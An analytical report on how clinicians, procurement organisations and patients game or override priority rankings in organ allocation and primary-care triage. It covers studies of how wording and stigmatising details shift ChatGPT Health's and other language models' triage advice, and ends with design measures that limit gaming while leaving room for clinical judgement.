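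At the 0.5 setting, Pollack and colleagues' most accurate model flagged 3,300 of the 4,944 better-quality kidneys that no one had accepted within 100 offers. It also flagged 1,870 that had been accepted by then, so more than a third of the bypasses it recommended for these kidneys would have skipped patients unnecessarily. A simpler version, built from readable rules, flagged 70% of the better-quality kidneys that were discarded. They suggest that these could have gone to patients, but this assumes that some hospital would have accepted them, and the model does not identify which one. Nobody has yet used it to allocate a kidney.

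### Whether bypasses save organs

If bypassing rescues organs, non-use should fall as bypassing spreads, but OPTN notes on its web page that the two rose together. This is weaker evidence against bypassing than it looks, because donors also became older and sicker over the same years, which would increase both the number of unused organs and attempts to place organs quickly. Non-use might have risen even more without the bypasses.

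The reverse trend has the same weakness. Kidney Transplant Collaborative (2026), an advocacy group, reports that the kidney discard rate fell in 2025, when bypassing was also falling. But donations from deceased donors and transplants of their kidneys fell too. Organisations may have recovered fewer doubtful kidneys, which would lower the discard rate without helping patients.

Henson and colleagues compared procurement organisations instead of years. Some placed 2% of their livers out of sequence and others 39%, but the organisations that did this more often did not get more organs from their donors than the rest. That counts against the rescue argument, although organisations with difficult donors may bypass the ranking more often, and for them an average yield may be a good result.

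In the paired-kidney study, Yu and colleagues addressed this objection by comparing two kidneys from the same donor. They found 4,313 donors with one kidney that went to a patient in the proper order and one that the organisation placed by bypass. The median position of the recipient was 9 for kidneys placed in order and 462 for those placed by bypass. The donor's age or illness can't explain why only one kidney of each pair needed a bypass to avoid going unused.

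The bypass didn't appear to save time either. The kidneys placed that way spent a median of 24.1 hours on ice, compared with 19.4 hours for the same donors' other kidneys. Only one in seven went to the hospital that had already accepted the other kidney. Yu and colleagues find this odd, because that hospital had just shown it was willing to take a kidney from that donor. Patient and kidney survival were about the same in both groups.

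This is the best evidence against the rescue argument, but the argument can still be defended. A hospital may accept one risky kidney but refuse two. The two kidneys may also differ, because one can have an injury or an awkward artery that the registry doesn't record. There is a hint of this in the data. Right kidneys, which surgeons often like less because the vein is shorter, made up 57.7% of the kidneys placed by bypass, when about half would be expected if the two kidneys were equally attractive. The extra hours on ice could be a reason for the bypass as well as a result of it.

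The study's greatest limitation is that it includes only transplanted kidneys, so it can't show how many would have gone unused without a bypass or how many went unused despite one. Its results do make it unlikely that most of these kidneys needed a bypass to be placed. In *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026), an interview about the results, the transplant surgeon Joel Adler, one of Yu's co-authors, still says there is little debate that some rescue pathway is needed.

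### Who gained and who lost

The pairs also show who benefits when a hospital chooses the recipient.

| Recipients | Kidney placed in order | Kidney placed by bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet on dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Median years on dialysis, for the others | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| College degree | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| White | 50.9% | 55.4% |
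| Women | 43.1% | 33.9% |

Some of these gaps would appear even if hospitals chose fairly. The kidney list ranks patients mainly by waiting time, so those further down have usually spent less time on dialysis. Patients whose antibodies rule out most donors get extra priority, and many of them are women, because pregnancy can cause such antibodies. A hospital that has to use a kidney within hours may also pick someone healthy who can come in at once. The table therefore shows that skipping the ranking tends to benefit people who already have other advantages, but it doesn't prove prejudice. These explanations don't make the result fair to the patients higher on the list.

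The patients who lost out are harder to count. Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Organ transplant system ‘in chaos’ as waiting lists are ignored* (2025), a reprint of the *New York Times* investigation, describes Marcus Edsall-Parr, a teenager who was first in line for a matching kidney that went to a man 3,557 places below him. Over five years, more than 1,200 people died after an organisation had skipped them near the top of a list. Some of their doctors would have refused the organ anyway, so bypasses did not cause all of these deaths. The investigation also found that hospitals kept "hot lists" of patients they preferred for out-of-order offers.

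### The lung score

Another remedy, tested in lung allocation, is to change the ranking so that organisations have less reason to depart from it. Since 2023, each lung candidate has had a single score out of 100 in place of fixed tiers and boundaries. A continuous score avoids abrupt changes in priority, but it can bring distant hospitals into every list. In a July 2025 letter, HRSA (2025) cited research that found 59% more lung offers after the change.

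In October 2025, HRSA reported that lung bypasses had risen since the new score began. On 20 November, OPTN's Board voted to raise the weight of placement efficiency, which rewards being close to the donor, from 10% to 15%. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* shows that every other weight shrank in proportion, including the weight of expected survival without a transplant, which fell from 25% to 23.6%.

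The shift is larger than it sounds. Suppose that a nearby candidate earns 80% of the placement points and a distant one earns 20%. Under the old weights, the distant candidate ranked first if they led by more than 6 points on the rest of the score. Under the new ones, they need a lead of about 9.5 of the old points. (The reform also changed how distance converts into points, so this is only a rough guide.)

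OPTN's Lung Committee had unanimously opposed the change. In a letter with other patient groups, Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) cites modelling shown to the committee in which waiting-list deaths rose, especially among patients who are hard to match. Very short patients and those with uncommon blood types match few donors, so they often depend on lungs from far away. The foundation also argues that lung bypassing had "largely resolved itself" by then, but the letter gives no figures. HRSA expects shorter journeys and better compliance but acknowledges that some bypassing will continue.

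The Board used an emergency procedure, and HRSA's *May 2026 update* (2026) confirms that the new weights took effect before public comment closed on 3 July. Many comments repeat a template from the patients' campaign, but the lung transplant programme at the University of Pennsylvania also strongly opposed the change. No final decision had appeared by early October.

The reform will tend to lower the recorded bypass rate, whatever its effect on deaths. An organisation might previously have skipped a sicker patient 900 miles away to give lungs to one nearby. If the new score ranks the nearby patient first, that patient still gets the lungs, but no bypass is recorded. A lower rate would therefore not show that the new ranking is better.

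### A faulty rule or poor compliance?

The lung vote treats frequent bypasses as a sign that the ranking is wrong, while the federal order of February 2025 treats them as a failure to follow it. One way to tell which explanation fits is to compare bypass rates across organs and organisations. If the ranking is at fault, bypasses should cluster on the organs it handles badly, whichever organisation is in charge. If compliance is at fault, bypass rates should vary between organisations that handle similar organs.

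There is some evidence that the allocation rule is faulty. *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions* notes that researchers attribute the rise in kidney bypasses to the 2021 circles and the new Medicare grades, which arrived at about the same time. OPTN's plan cites research in which the organisations that bypassed most also had more low-quality kidneys, and argues that the system can't handle today's complicated donors. *Fixing a Mismatch* proposes changing the sequence to give older kidneys to older patients nearby, as surgeons now do out of sequence.

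Poor compliance seems the better-supported explanation, judging by the pairs and the livers. Kidney bypasses more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, after the circles were in place, and they involved organs of every quality. The range for livers, from 2% to 39%, is also very wide for organisations under one national rule, although neighbouring organisations tend to behave alike, which suggests that local conditions matter. Most likely, the circles and the grades gave organisations a reason to skip the list, and weak enforcement let them do it for organs that didn't need it.

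A hospital could make the same comparison if its nurses often overrode an AI triage tool. Overrides concentrated on one presenting complaint would suggest that the software was the cause, while overrides concentrated in one team would suggest that the staff were. No published study of a deployed tool appears to have made this comparison, and organ allocation is only an analogy.

### The proposals in 2026

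HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) describes three drafts that a working group had delivered by January. They define what counts as an "offer", set out a fast track for hard-to-place kidneys, and suggest ways to improve compliance. HRSA had also begun compiling compliance reports on all 55 organisations and had told OPTN to pause work on smooth scores like the one for lungs. The drafts were due to go out for public comment, but none seems to have appeared by early October.

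The fast track will be the hardest part to get right. An earlier version counted a kidney as hard to place if it had been on ice for more than six hours when a hospital accepted it. HRSA objected in its July 2025 letter that nobody could audit this, because later entries overwrite the recorded times, and that an organisation might overstate them. A member of OPTN's kidney committee asked what would stop hospitals from listing every patient as eligible for the fast track. The committee had put that question off until after the policy took effect, but HRSA wanted at least an estimate before then.

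## Patients who answer to forms and chatbots

A patient who fills in an online form at a general practice supplies nearly everything the practice knows about the new problem. The patient therefore has more influence over the inputs than a transplant doctor or a procurement organisation does, but has no formal way to override the result.

### How words become inputs

Most requests combine ticked boxes with free text. *The Use of Online Consultation Systems and Patient Experience of Primary Care* describes one English system in which patients tick whether the problem is new, existing or something else, then explain it in short answers. Staff often read the text, but some tools apply fixed rules to the answers or search the text for certain words. In a comment under Pulse's *Patients reporting life-threatening conditions through online tools, GPs warn*, the co-founder of eConsult, a widely used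 form, wrote that the form already picked up words relating to self-harm and would soon check for hundreds of other urgent words and phrases.

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, processes the whole text, so any phrase can affect the result, even one unrelated to the illness.

A man with a tight chest might truthfully type "chest pain", "tightness" or "a bit breathless". A nurse seeing him in person could ask which he meant and would notice if he was sweating. *How do primary care consultation dynamics affect the timeliness of cancer diagnosis*, a UK interview study, notes that non-verbal clues like this can be lost when patients have to describe symptoms by phone or on a form.

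A nurse can override a triage tool by entering a different level, but patients who disagree with it can only answer again, phone, turn up in person or go elsewhere. Even these routes may lead back to the triage doctor. At one practice in *Challenges to quality in contemporary, hybrid general practice*, patients could book an in-person appointment only if that doctor allowed it. Swedish patients in *Patients’ Experiences With Using a Digital Platform for Chat-Based Consultation* worried that a symptom checker would ask the wrong questions and not let them go back, and several logged out and started again. In *Choreographing Triage*, an observational study of NHS triage doctors, some patients came to the practice in person to avoid the form.

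A second form is an informal appeal, but it also lets the patient change the information used for triage. It may sound more urgent than the first because the patient forgot a symptom the first time or because they invented one, and the practice often can't tell which from the text.

### Exaggeration in general practice

Turner, Morris and colleagues (2021) interviewed 19 patients and 18 staff about online forms between February 2019 and January 2020, at seven or eight practices (the paper's methods section and abstract differ). Their paper, *Unintended consequences of online consultations*, reported no exaggeration by patients, who were more often unsure how to word a request, partly because they didn't know who would read it.

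Some of the apparent urgency came from the software. Staff at a practice with automated triage said the software was too cautious because it flagged minor problems as needing an appointment. It also raised safety alerts when patients wrote at night that they felt a bit low, even though they hadn't asked to be seen.

The lack of reported exaggeration is weak evidence that patients were honest. The interviewers were asking about other things, and a patient who had exaggerated had little reason to mention it. Most of the practices also received few online requests at the time, so staff had seen little of how patients used the forms.

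Later interviews describe exaggeration. In *The use of online consultation tools for common mental health conditions*, some practitioners said that patients exaggerated symptoms to be seen sooner, and some patients said they used particular words for the same purpose. One patient said she had to "bend" the form to make it work. In *I wish they heard my story rather than my conditions*, a study of young people seeking mental health support, one participant scored 10 on every question because he feared that a lower score would disqualify him. Others exaggerated to make sure staff understood how distressed they were.

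*Choreographing Triage* reports that patients had learned words that signal urgent need. One woman ignored the questions and filled every field with the same plea to see someone, in capital letters. She said nothing false and hid nothing, so she wasn't gaming the form, but she may still have been seen sooner than a patient who answered calmly.

These accounts are good evidence that some patients exaggerate, but they can't show how many. Practitioners may also suspect exaggeration where there is none. According to a review of trials, *Electronic Symptom Reporting Between Patient and Provider*, people generally report more symptoms, and more serious ones, through a computer than face to face or by phone. If they are being more candid, the form is more accurate than the phone call. So if patients seem sicker after a practice moves online, the practice can't conclude that they are gaming the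 form.

Two analyses of larger datasets don't settle the question either, because they measure demand and satisfaction but don't compare what patients typed with what a doctor later found. *The Use of Online Consultation Systems and Patient Experience of Primary Care* links the number of online requests at English practices to a national patient survey. *Digital Triage in General Practice*, an unreviewed analysis by the blogger amcunningham72, covers about 6,000 practices in February 2026. In the third of practices that received the most forms for their size, 42% of the forms arrived between 8 and 10 in the morning. Sending a form early is no more dishonest than phoning early, and the author suggests that patients may assume early requests get faster replies, or may know that a practice stops accepting forms once it is full.

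### Understatement and the wrong form

Exaggeration can also backfire. In *Total triage as an antidote to selfish patients*, Rog describes patients at her Runcorn practice who claimed warning signs they didn't have, hoping for an urgent GP appointment. The practice sent them to A&E, the hospital emergency department, instead.

If a form sends the most serious cases to hospital, a patient who wants to see a GP has a reason to answer mildly. Suppose that a form asks patients to rate their symptoms from 0 to 10 and responds as follows:

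| Rating | Result |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Routine appointment in two weeks |
| 4–6 | GP appointment today |
| 7–10 | Advice to call an ambulance or go to A&E |

A patient whose true rating is 2 gets a same-day GP appointment by answering 4, and a patient whose true rating is 8 gets one by answering 6. Both requests look moderately urgent to the practice, although the first patient could have waited and the second should be in hospital. A practice that checked only the highest ratings for gaming would miss both.

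The patient at 8 understates their need for care, so they aren't gaming the form in the sense used so far. The risk falls mainly on them, while the patient at 2 takes an appointment from someone else.

There is little evidence that patients understate their symptoms to avoid hospital. A pseudonymous comment under the Pulse article says that patients have worked out how high they can rate their symptoms without being told to call 999. Pulse allows only GPs to comment on its articles, but this is one person's remark, with no data. *I wish they heard my story rather than my conditions* mentions understatement when young people had to disclose risk, but in mental health assessments. Rog writes that some patients play down serious symptoms because they don't like to bother anyone, so they aren't trying to influence the triage result. She thinks her practice's triage system has made these patients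 easier to spot.

Patients may also answer carelessly. In *What helps patients access web-based services in primary care*, survey respondents called the emergency screening questions on such forms stupid and repetitive. One complained of being asked whether her heart had stopped. A patient who sees the safety questions as an obstacle may click through them and miss one that applies to them.

Since October 2025, when practices in England had to start keeping their forms open all day, doctors have mostly complained about urgent requests on forms meant for something else. Caroline Delves, a GP in Norfolk, told Pulse that one patient used a change-of-address form to report vomiting blood all weekend. Another, who couldn't breathe, used a form for non-urgent conditions. Unlike patients who claim priority they don't deserve, these patients had put themselves in a slower queue, perhaps because they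 didn't understand the categories or used whichever form they found first.

Pulse also surveyed 431 GPs and practice managers and found that 67% were worried about patient safety because of the change. Worried people are probably more likely to answer such a survey, and the doctors' union was in dispute with the government over the new rule, so the figure is weak evidence of how many patients came to harm. NHS England replied that patients are more satisfied at practices that already offered the service, and that it had given practices guidance on urgent requests. Before the change, HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, had said in *Patient and staff concerns over GP online consultation tools* that evidence of harm from such tools might be limited. Delves described only a few cases, but they are specific, and a practice that read its administrative forms last would have delayed these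 patients' care.

### How easily wording moves a chatbot

When staff read a patient's form, they have a chance to catch misleading wording. Consumer chatbots advise patients without that check. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and within days Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested how well it judged urgency (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026).

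Doctors wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results. The researchers varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient mentioned an obstacle to getting care, and whether they passed on a misleading opinion, such as a friend's view that it was nothing serious. This produced 960 requests, each made in a new conversation. For each request, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four recommendations, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department.

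Half of the requests concerned borderline cases, in which doctors considered two neighbouring levels acceptable. In these cases, the recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 responses (3.3%) without a misleading opinion and 32 of 240 (13.3%) with one, a fourfold rise in the raw counts. A model that allows for differences between scenarios gave the reported odds ratio of 11.7, with a wide plausible range of 3.7 to 36.6. Misleading opinions had no significant effect in clear cases.

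The result is good evidence that a bystander's opinion can change the advice, but much weaker evidence that playing symptoms down moves the advice further than playing them up. The abstract describes the result as the effect of family or friends minimising symptoms, and says that most shifts were towards less urgent care. But some of the opinions were false alarms, and the majority was only 21 of 40 shifts. Of the 32 shifts that followed a bystander's opinion, 30 stayed within the range that doctors considered acceptable.

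The study's best-known finding is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, advising patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. This comes from just two scenarios, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an extra test with strokes and other textbook emergencies, it made no such errors. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* likewise found that six models generally recognised emergencies well, and puts their overall accuracy at 89%. (Half of its cases were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50%.)

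Irrelevant details made a much larger difference in one scenario about suicidal thoughts. When the request included only the patient's symptoms and history, ChatGPT Health displayed a link to a crisis line in all 16 responses. When it also included normal blood results, the link appeared in none of the 16, even though blood tests don't show whether a suicidal patient is safe.

Ramaswamy and colleagues used written scenarios, but real patients may leave out more information or ask follow-up questions. They tested the service over only three days in January, and OpenAI may have changed it since.

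### One detail in the record

A second experiment used the records of real patients, so the researchers knew what had happened to each one. Philip Jarrett and colleagues paired emergency patients who had looked about equally ill on arrival, but only one in each pair later got much worse. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), the records came from two US hospitals, and three open-source language models had to choose which patient should have priority. Given only neutral clinical information, the models performed well above chance.

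The researchers then added one detail at a time, making 221,556 comparisons across 18 kinds of detail (Alexander, 2026, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*). In up to 9.4% of comparisons, describing a patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department switched the model's choice away from the patient who later got worse. Adding a history of psychiatric emergencies did the same in up to 9.5%. These are the highest figures for any combination of model and hospital, so the typical effect was smaller. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shifts.

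Stigmatising descriptions had a larger negative effect than neutral ones, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But some of the paired descriptions differ in substance as well as tone. One pair contrasts a patient on maintenance treatment for opioid addiction with a patient who injected heroin that day. Recent injection carries its own risks, which a doctor would take into account, so the gap isn't purely an effect of wording.

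Another limit of the design, at least as Alexander describes it, is that it adds the detail only to the patient who later got worse, so any drop in priority counts as harm. The models might still be right, on average, to give frequent visitors lower priority if those patients deteriorate less often. The experiment shows that the label affects the ranking, but researchers would also need to add it to the patients who stayed well to find out whether ignoring it would improve the ranking overall.

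Neither experiment tested a tool while it was sorting a real queue. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) reports discriminatory shifts when a model receives positive or negative descriptions of patients, but human triage isn't neutral either. The paper cites research on more than five million emergency visits, which found that staff had assigned the wrong level to about a third of the most urgent cases and that Black men were 41% more likely than white women to be under-triaged.

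### Why this makes gaming cheaper

A patient who can move up a queue by rephrasing a request doesn't have to lie. Let *s*(*x*, *w*) be the score for a patient with facts *x* who uses wording *w*. The gain from changing *w*₀ to *w*₁ is

*s*(*x*, *w*₁) − *s*(*x*, *w*₀).

If both versions are true, an auditor who checked every statement against the medical record would find nothing wrong.

In the earlier example, inflating a score to reach the urgent tier at 50 was worthwhile if it took fewer than 5 points. Now suppose better wording adds 3 points with no effort. A patient at 48 can reach the urgent tier by rephrasing alone. A patient at 43 can rephrase to reach 46, then inflate the score by the remaining 4 points. Everyone between 42 and 50 now has a reason to game the score.

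The same sensitivity harms people who aren't trying to influence the score. A patient whose true score is 51 belongs in the urgent tier. If writing that her sister thinks it's nothing lowers her score by 3 points, she drops to 48 and misses the tier. This could happen even if no other patient exaggerated.

Patients can also improve their chances of being marked urgent by rewording and resubmitting a request. This favors people with time to retype the form, who aren't necessarily the sickest. If each wording of a borderline request has a 10% chance of being marked urgent, a patient who submits five versions has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one will be, provided that the results are independent and nobody compares the versions.

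One objection is that wording often carries medical information. A doctor rightly reacts differently to "the worst headache of my life" and "a bit of a headache", and a program that ignored the difference would be dangerous. A friend's reassurance might also be informative if the friend had seen the patient. In the ChatGPT Health test, such opinions mattered only in borderline cases, where doctors could defend either answer. That is somewhat reassuring for patient safety but less so for gaming, because borderline patients are the ones a small nudge can move across a threshold.

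How much this matters also depends on what the tool provides. ChatGPT Health gives advice, so exaggerating to it doesn't win a scarce appointment, and someone who wants a true answer has good reason to be honest. Patients have a much stronger incentive to game a tool that sorts requests to a GP practice. Neither wording experiment tested the urgency-flagging add-on to Patchs or the AI triage tool planned for the NHS App.

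Hospital staff put most of the stigmatising details in the record, and patients can't rephrase them. But patients who write their own history can leave such details out. A patient who expects a psychiatric history to move her down the queue has a reason not to mention it, and the doctor may then prescribe without knowing what she already takes.

### Who gains from knowing what to write

People who have used a form before learn where each answer leads. Those who write clearly also have an advantage, because nobody is there to prompt patients as they write. One patient told Turner and colleagues that in a face-to-face conversation she could keep checking that the doctor had understood, but with a form she could not. A Swedish patient wondered how much to write to be taken seriously. Forms can be hardest for the people who need care most. Some respondents in *What helps patients access web-based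 services in primary care* said that the number of questions made forms especially difficult for people with mental or physical health problems.

One GP told Turner and colleagues that their practice informally fitted in older patients who turned up without an appointment, but didn't advertise this. Such an exception helps only the patients who hear about it or come in anyway. At another practice, a GP gave a next-day appointment to a patient who had emailed, then realised that others with a similar need might still be trying to get through by phone.

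Forms also help deaf patients and people who can't phone during working hours. In the most deprived fifth of practices in the analysis by amcunningham72, the share of cancers found through urgent referral was 50.4% where online requests were common and 48.5% where they were rare. The practices chose how much to use the forms, so better management could explain the difference. Overall, 74% of patients at the practices with the most online requests reported a good experience, compared with 80% at those with the fewest.

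A chatbot that drafts the request could narrow the gap in writing skill. Someone who speaks little English could describe a symptom in their own language and send a clear paragraph. But as with doctors' letters to review boards, the draft could include symptoms that nobody reported, and the reader would learn less about the patient from polished writing. Patients who still wrote their own requests would be at a disadvantage, and they are probably the people who struggle with the form now.

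None of these studies measures whether skilled writers, experienced users or people who draft their requests with a chatbot are seen sooner than equally ill patients. The closest is *Healthcare inequalities in general practice due to educational level*, a Dutch study that covers what patients with different levels of education ask their GPs for and how the GPs respond, but not how soon patients are seen. It includes consultations of every kind from 2014 to 2022, nearly all before chatbots like ChatGPT were available. A direct test would need the original text of many requests, the priority each one received, and the findings of a doctor who examined the patient without reading the form.

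## Designs that limit gaming and leave room for judgement

Almost any measure that makes gaming harder also makes some honest claims harder, so designers have to weigh the gaming it prevents against the honest claims it hinders. Some measures change the score, and others change the rules for overriding it. No published study appears to have tested any of them against gaming in a deployed AI triage tool. Most of the evidence comes from theory and from organ allocation, where the rules are mostly not machine-learned.

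### Inputs that are hard to alter

If doctors choose balloon pumps partly because patients with pumps get higher priority, the obvious remedy is to stop using pumps to set priority. Anagnostides and colleagues recommend relying less on device use and waiting time, which hospitals can influence, and more on facts they can't.

The most developed attempt for heart transplants is the US Candidate Risk Score, which runs from 1 to 50, with higher scores for more urgent patients. According to Ahn and colleagues, it combines five laboratory values: bilirubin, sodium, albumin, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, and BNP, a hormone that a strained heart releases. It also has two device indicators, one for durable pumps that support the left side of the heart and one for ECMO and surgically implanted temporary pumps. Treatment can change laboratory values too, and doctors decide when to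 draw blood, but the laboratory keeps its own record of each result.

The researchers started from the French score and added other measurements. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that they used data on more than 16,900 adult candidates to see how the score related to deaths within six weeks of listing. OR Manager's *Researchers test alternative approach to ranking US heart transplant candidates* (2024) reports that the score outperformed the six statuses. The statuses are a fairly weak benchmark, since a preprint, *Evaluation of the OPTN Six-Status Heart Allocation System*, found that they separate patients poorly by risk and underestimate the danger to the sickest.

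This version of the score gives points for ECMO but not for a balloon pump. The score therefore still depends partly on treatment, but ECMO is so invasive that few doctors would use it just to raise a patient's priority.

Leaving every device out of the score would create a different problem. Lyden, White and Parker report in *Development of an Evidence-Based Medical Urgency Score for Adult Heart Transplant Candidates* that in March 2024 some members of OPTN's heart committee worried about how durable pumps affect laboratory values. A working pump improves blood results, so a patient who would die without it can look fairly healthy. If the score counted only blood results, treating a patient well would lower that patient's priority.

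A device indicator can offset this, but no single number of points is right for everyone. In this invented example, a pump is worth 10 points.

| Patient | Score before the pump | Blood-test points with the pump | Score with the pump | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very ill, improves somewhat | 40 | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| Very ill, improves a lot | 40 | 25 | 35 | −5 |
| Borderline, barely improves | 30 | 28 | 38 | +8 |

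The borderline patient, who needed the pump least, gains the most priority from it.

A second version of the score might reduce this problem. OPTN heard in August 2025 that this version can count the same blood result differently depending on which device, if any, the patient has. But it also adds balloon pumps and the Impella as inputs, and takes account of how long a patient has been on a device. These additions make sense for prediction, because patients on the devices are at higher risk, but they could again let doctors raise a patient's priority through their choice of device. A developer who looks only at accuracy on past records will keep any input that predicts death, including one that doctors can change at will.

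The new version ranked patients by risk better than the six statuses and made accurate predictions for most groups, but it was less accurate for candidates who held status 2 by exception. The committee was also concerned that patients leave the data when they get a heart, so nobody sees whether they would have died without it. The registry's statisticians proposed giving more weight to similar patients who are still waiting. For example, if half of a group receive hearts within six weeks, each of the others counts double. This works only if the records contain the factors that determined who got a heart, which is doubtful for exceptions because doctors give their reasons in free text.

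The committee made no decision. Members discussed using the score within a standard exception system, which would give reviewers a number to compare with the doctor's account.

### Causes and mere correlates

Anagnostides and colleagues also suggest using causal inference, a set of statistical methods for separating causes from correlations, to find inputs with a causal link to urgency. A balloon pump predicts death because doctors give pumps to very sick patients. Putting one into a healthier patient raises the predicted risk without making that patient equally sick. Very low blood pressure, by contrast, is itself dangerous, so a patient whose pressure really is that low has a legitimate claim to priority.

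Emergency departments have inputs of both kinds. The tool that Taylor and colleagues studied uses how a patient arrived, and people who come by ambulance are sicker on average. If patients learned that arriving by ambulance raised their priority, more of them might call one, and the input would become less informative.

How easily people can change or misreport an input matters more for gaming than whether the input is a cause. BNP is mainly a sign of a strained heart, but it is a good input because it is hard to change without changing the strain. Pain can directly affect how urgently someone needs care, but anyone can overstate it. Restricting a score to causes would therefore go too far. Establishing causes also takes experiments or strong assumptions, and a score without useful correlates would be wrong about more patients, so doctors would need to override it more often.

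### Continuous scores

OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Hearts* proposes replacing the tiers with a composite score. Candidates would earn points for several attributes, each with its own weight. This would soften the large jumps in priority that tiers create, but the inputs would still be open to manipulation.

It also weakens the temptation to inflate scores but extends it to more patients. Suppose 300 patients are spread evenly over a 50-point scale. Each additional point moves a patient past about six others, wherever the patient starts. Under a tier system, the same point would make no difference to most patients but would lift a few into a higher tier. Without tiers, auditors would also lose a useful clue, because inflated readings would no longer cluster just past a threshold.

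The advantage is clearer for exceptions, because a board would no longer have to choose between two widely spaced statuses. It could grant five extra points to a patient whose score is slightly too low, so a weak request would gain less. Refusing part of a request would also be easier than refusing all of it.

Some evidence suggests that ranking patients can produce more benefit than using fixed cut-offs. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ferzana (2026) simulated 500 patients competing for 50 scans and 30 monitored beds. Giving these to the patients expected to benefit most produced 18–25% more benefit than giving them to patients above a risk threshold, with equally accurate predictions. Part of the gain may come from using expected benefit instead of risk, rather than from ranking itself. The simulation did not include gaming or overrides.

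Continuous scores can also make allocation slower and more complicated, as the lung score did by adding more distant hospitals to each list. Distance is not an issue within an emergency department, but staff still need a few clear levels to decide who goes straight to a doctor. The department could keep those levels and use a continuous score to order patients within each one.

### Reasons, expiry dates and triggers

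On a form with structured reasons, clinicians choose a reason from a list and add the finding that supports it. Reviewers can then compare similar requests and check the finding against the record. But clinicians learn which reasons get requests approved, and the list works poorly for patients with unusual conditions.

Adding an "other" category helps patients who fit none of the listed categories, but it can undo much of the benefit of having fixed categories. Anagnostides and colleagues found that about 20% of US heart candidates between 2010 and 2024 left the list for reasons other than a transplant or death. For nearly a third of these, the recorded reason was "Other", so the registry doesn't show what happened to them. A better design would let clinicians choose "other" but require a sentence of explanation and send more of those cases to reviewers.

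Expiry dates limit how long a weak upgrade can last. If the daily chance of getting a heart is 3%, as in the earlier example, an upgrade that lasts 30 days gives a 60% chance of a transplant, against 19% for one that lasts seven days. The hospital can apply for an extension. OPTN sets separate requirements for extensions and proposed changing them in *Amend Status Extension Requirements in Adult Heart Allocation Policy*.

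Making overrides expire does little to limit gaming where the patient gets the benefit within hours, as in an emergency department. It also creates work for honest doctors, whose patients can lose priority because someone missed a deadline. Reminding staff to reassess the patient is safer than automatically lowering the patient's priority.

Fixed triggers limit when an override is allowed. Anagnostides and colleagues propose that a procurement organisation should be able to depart from the list only under set conditions, such as a certain time on ice combined with other factors. It would then offer the organ by a published rule, for example to every hospital within a certain distance. The published rule may matter more than the triggers, because an organisation that can't choose who benefits from a bypass has much less reason to exaggerate the need for one.

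The trigger creates a sharp cutoff, and someone has to record the time honestly. It also stops experienced staff from acting early on an organ they correctly expect to be hard to place. Closer scrutiny may achieve part of the same effect without a trigger. Anagnostides and colleagues report that the share of organs placed out of sequence fell from 20% in 2024 to 9% by early 2026, after federal regulators began to look into the practice. That figure has the weakness described earlier, because organisations may also have changed how they record bypasses.

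### Caps and separate decision-makers

A cap limits each hospital or department to a fixed number of overrides. If staff can use only five in a shift, they have a reason to save them for the patients who need them most.

A cap on overrides per shift is hard to set because it limits honest and dishonest overrides alike, and the number of patients who deserve an upgrade varies from shift to shift. Suppose a department has an average of three such patients a shift, and they arrive at random. A cap of five would be too low in about one shift in 12. A cap of eight would be too low in only about one shift in 260, but in an average shift it would leave five overrides available for patients who don't need them.

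Caps over a fixed period can also distort when staff use overrides. US heart programmes face a reporting deadline in April, and Anagnostides and colleagues found that transplants and acceptance rates rose in May. The change was small, and they say it needs a more rigorous causal analysis, but it would be consistent with hospitals postponing riskier operations until a new period began. A department with a monthly cap might similarly save overrides early in the month and use them freely at the end.

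In organ allocation, the closest proposal to a cap on overrides comes from Anagnostides and colleagues, who suggest credit systems that would encourage hospitals to accept more organs. They note similar ideas in kidney exchange, which encourage hospitals to report their patients and donors truthfully. They also acknowledge that some refusals may correct a poor ranking. Some overrides may likewise correct a wrong score, so it makes little sense to limit them before checking how often the score is wrong.

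Another option is to take the decision away from the treating doctor. Protocols for rationing ventilators in a pandemic commonly give it to a triage officer, a senior clinician who isn't caring for any of the patients. The treating doctor supplies the facts, and the officer applies the criteria. In the earlier model of gaming pressure, the value of an upgrade is high for a doctor loyal to one patient and close to zero for the officer.

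Separating the triage officer from the treating doctor doesn't stop the doctor from exaggerating the facts. It may also remove the reason for having overrides, since the officer hasn't seen what the doctor saw at the bedside. Separation doesn't guarantee strict decisions either. Members of the US heart boards aren't treating the patients, yet they approve nearly all requests. A triage officer would probably refuse more weak claims if they were responsible for the whole queue and could see who would have to wait longer.

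### Learning from overrides

If nurses repeatedly override a tool for the same reason, the tool may be missing something. Singh and colleagues propose checking lessons from overrides against patients' outcomes. This is the right principle, but gaming makes it harder to apply because every inflated claim also comes with a reason.

Suppose nurses often upgrade chemotherapy patients with a fever, and 20% of these patients turn out to have a dangerous infection, compared with 5% of other patients with the same score. That difference supports adding chemotherapy and temperature to the score as inputs, and both are easy to check. If nurses upgrade patients who "look unwell", and only 5% of them have a serious illness, that reason adds nothing on average and shouldn't change the score.

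Turning an override reason into a model input can be risky even if the reason predicts well. Suppose "looks grey" is right 20% of the time while nurses use it sparingly. Once ticking a "looks grey" box automatically raises the score, more nurses have a reason to tick it, and nobody can verify afterwards how the patient looked. Developers should therefore add only the reasons that rest on checkable facts and leave the rest to overrides. This will keep some useful knowledge out of the score, which is a good argument for keeping the override channel open.

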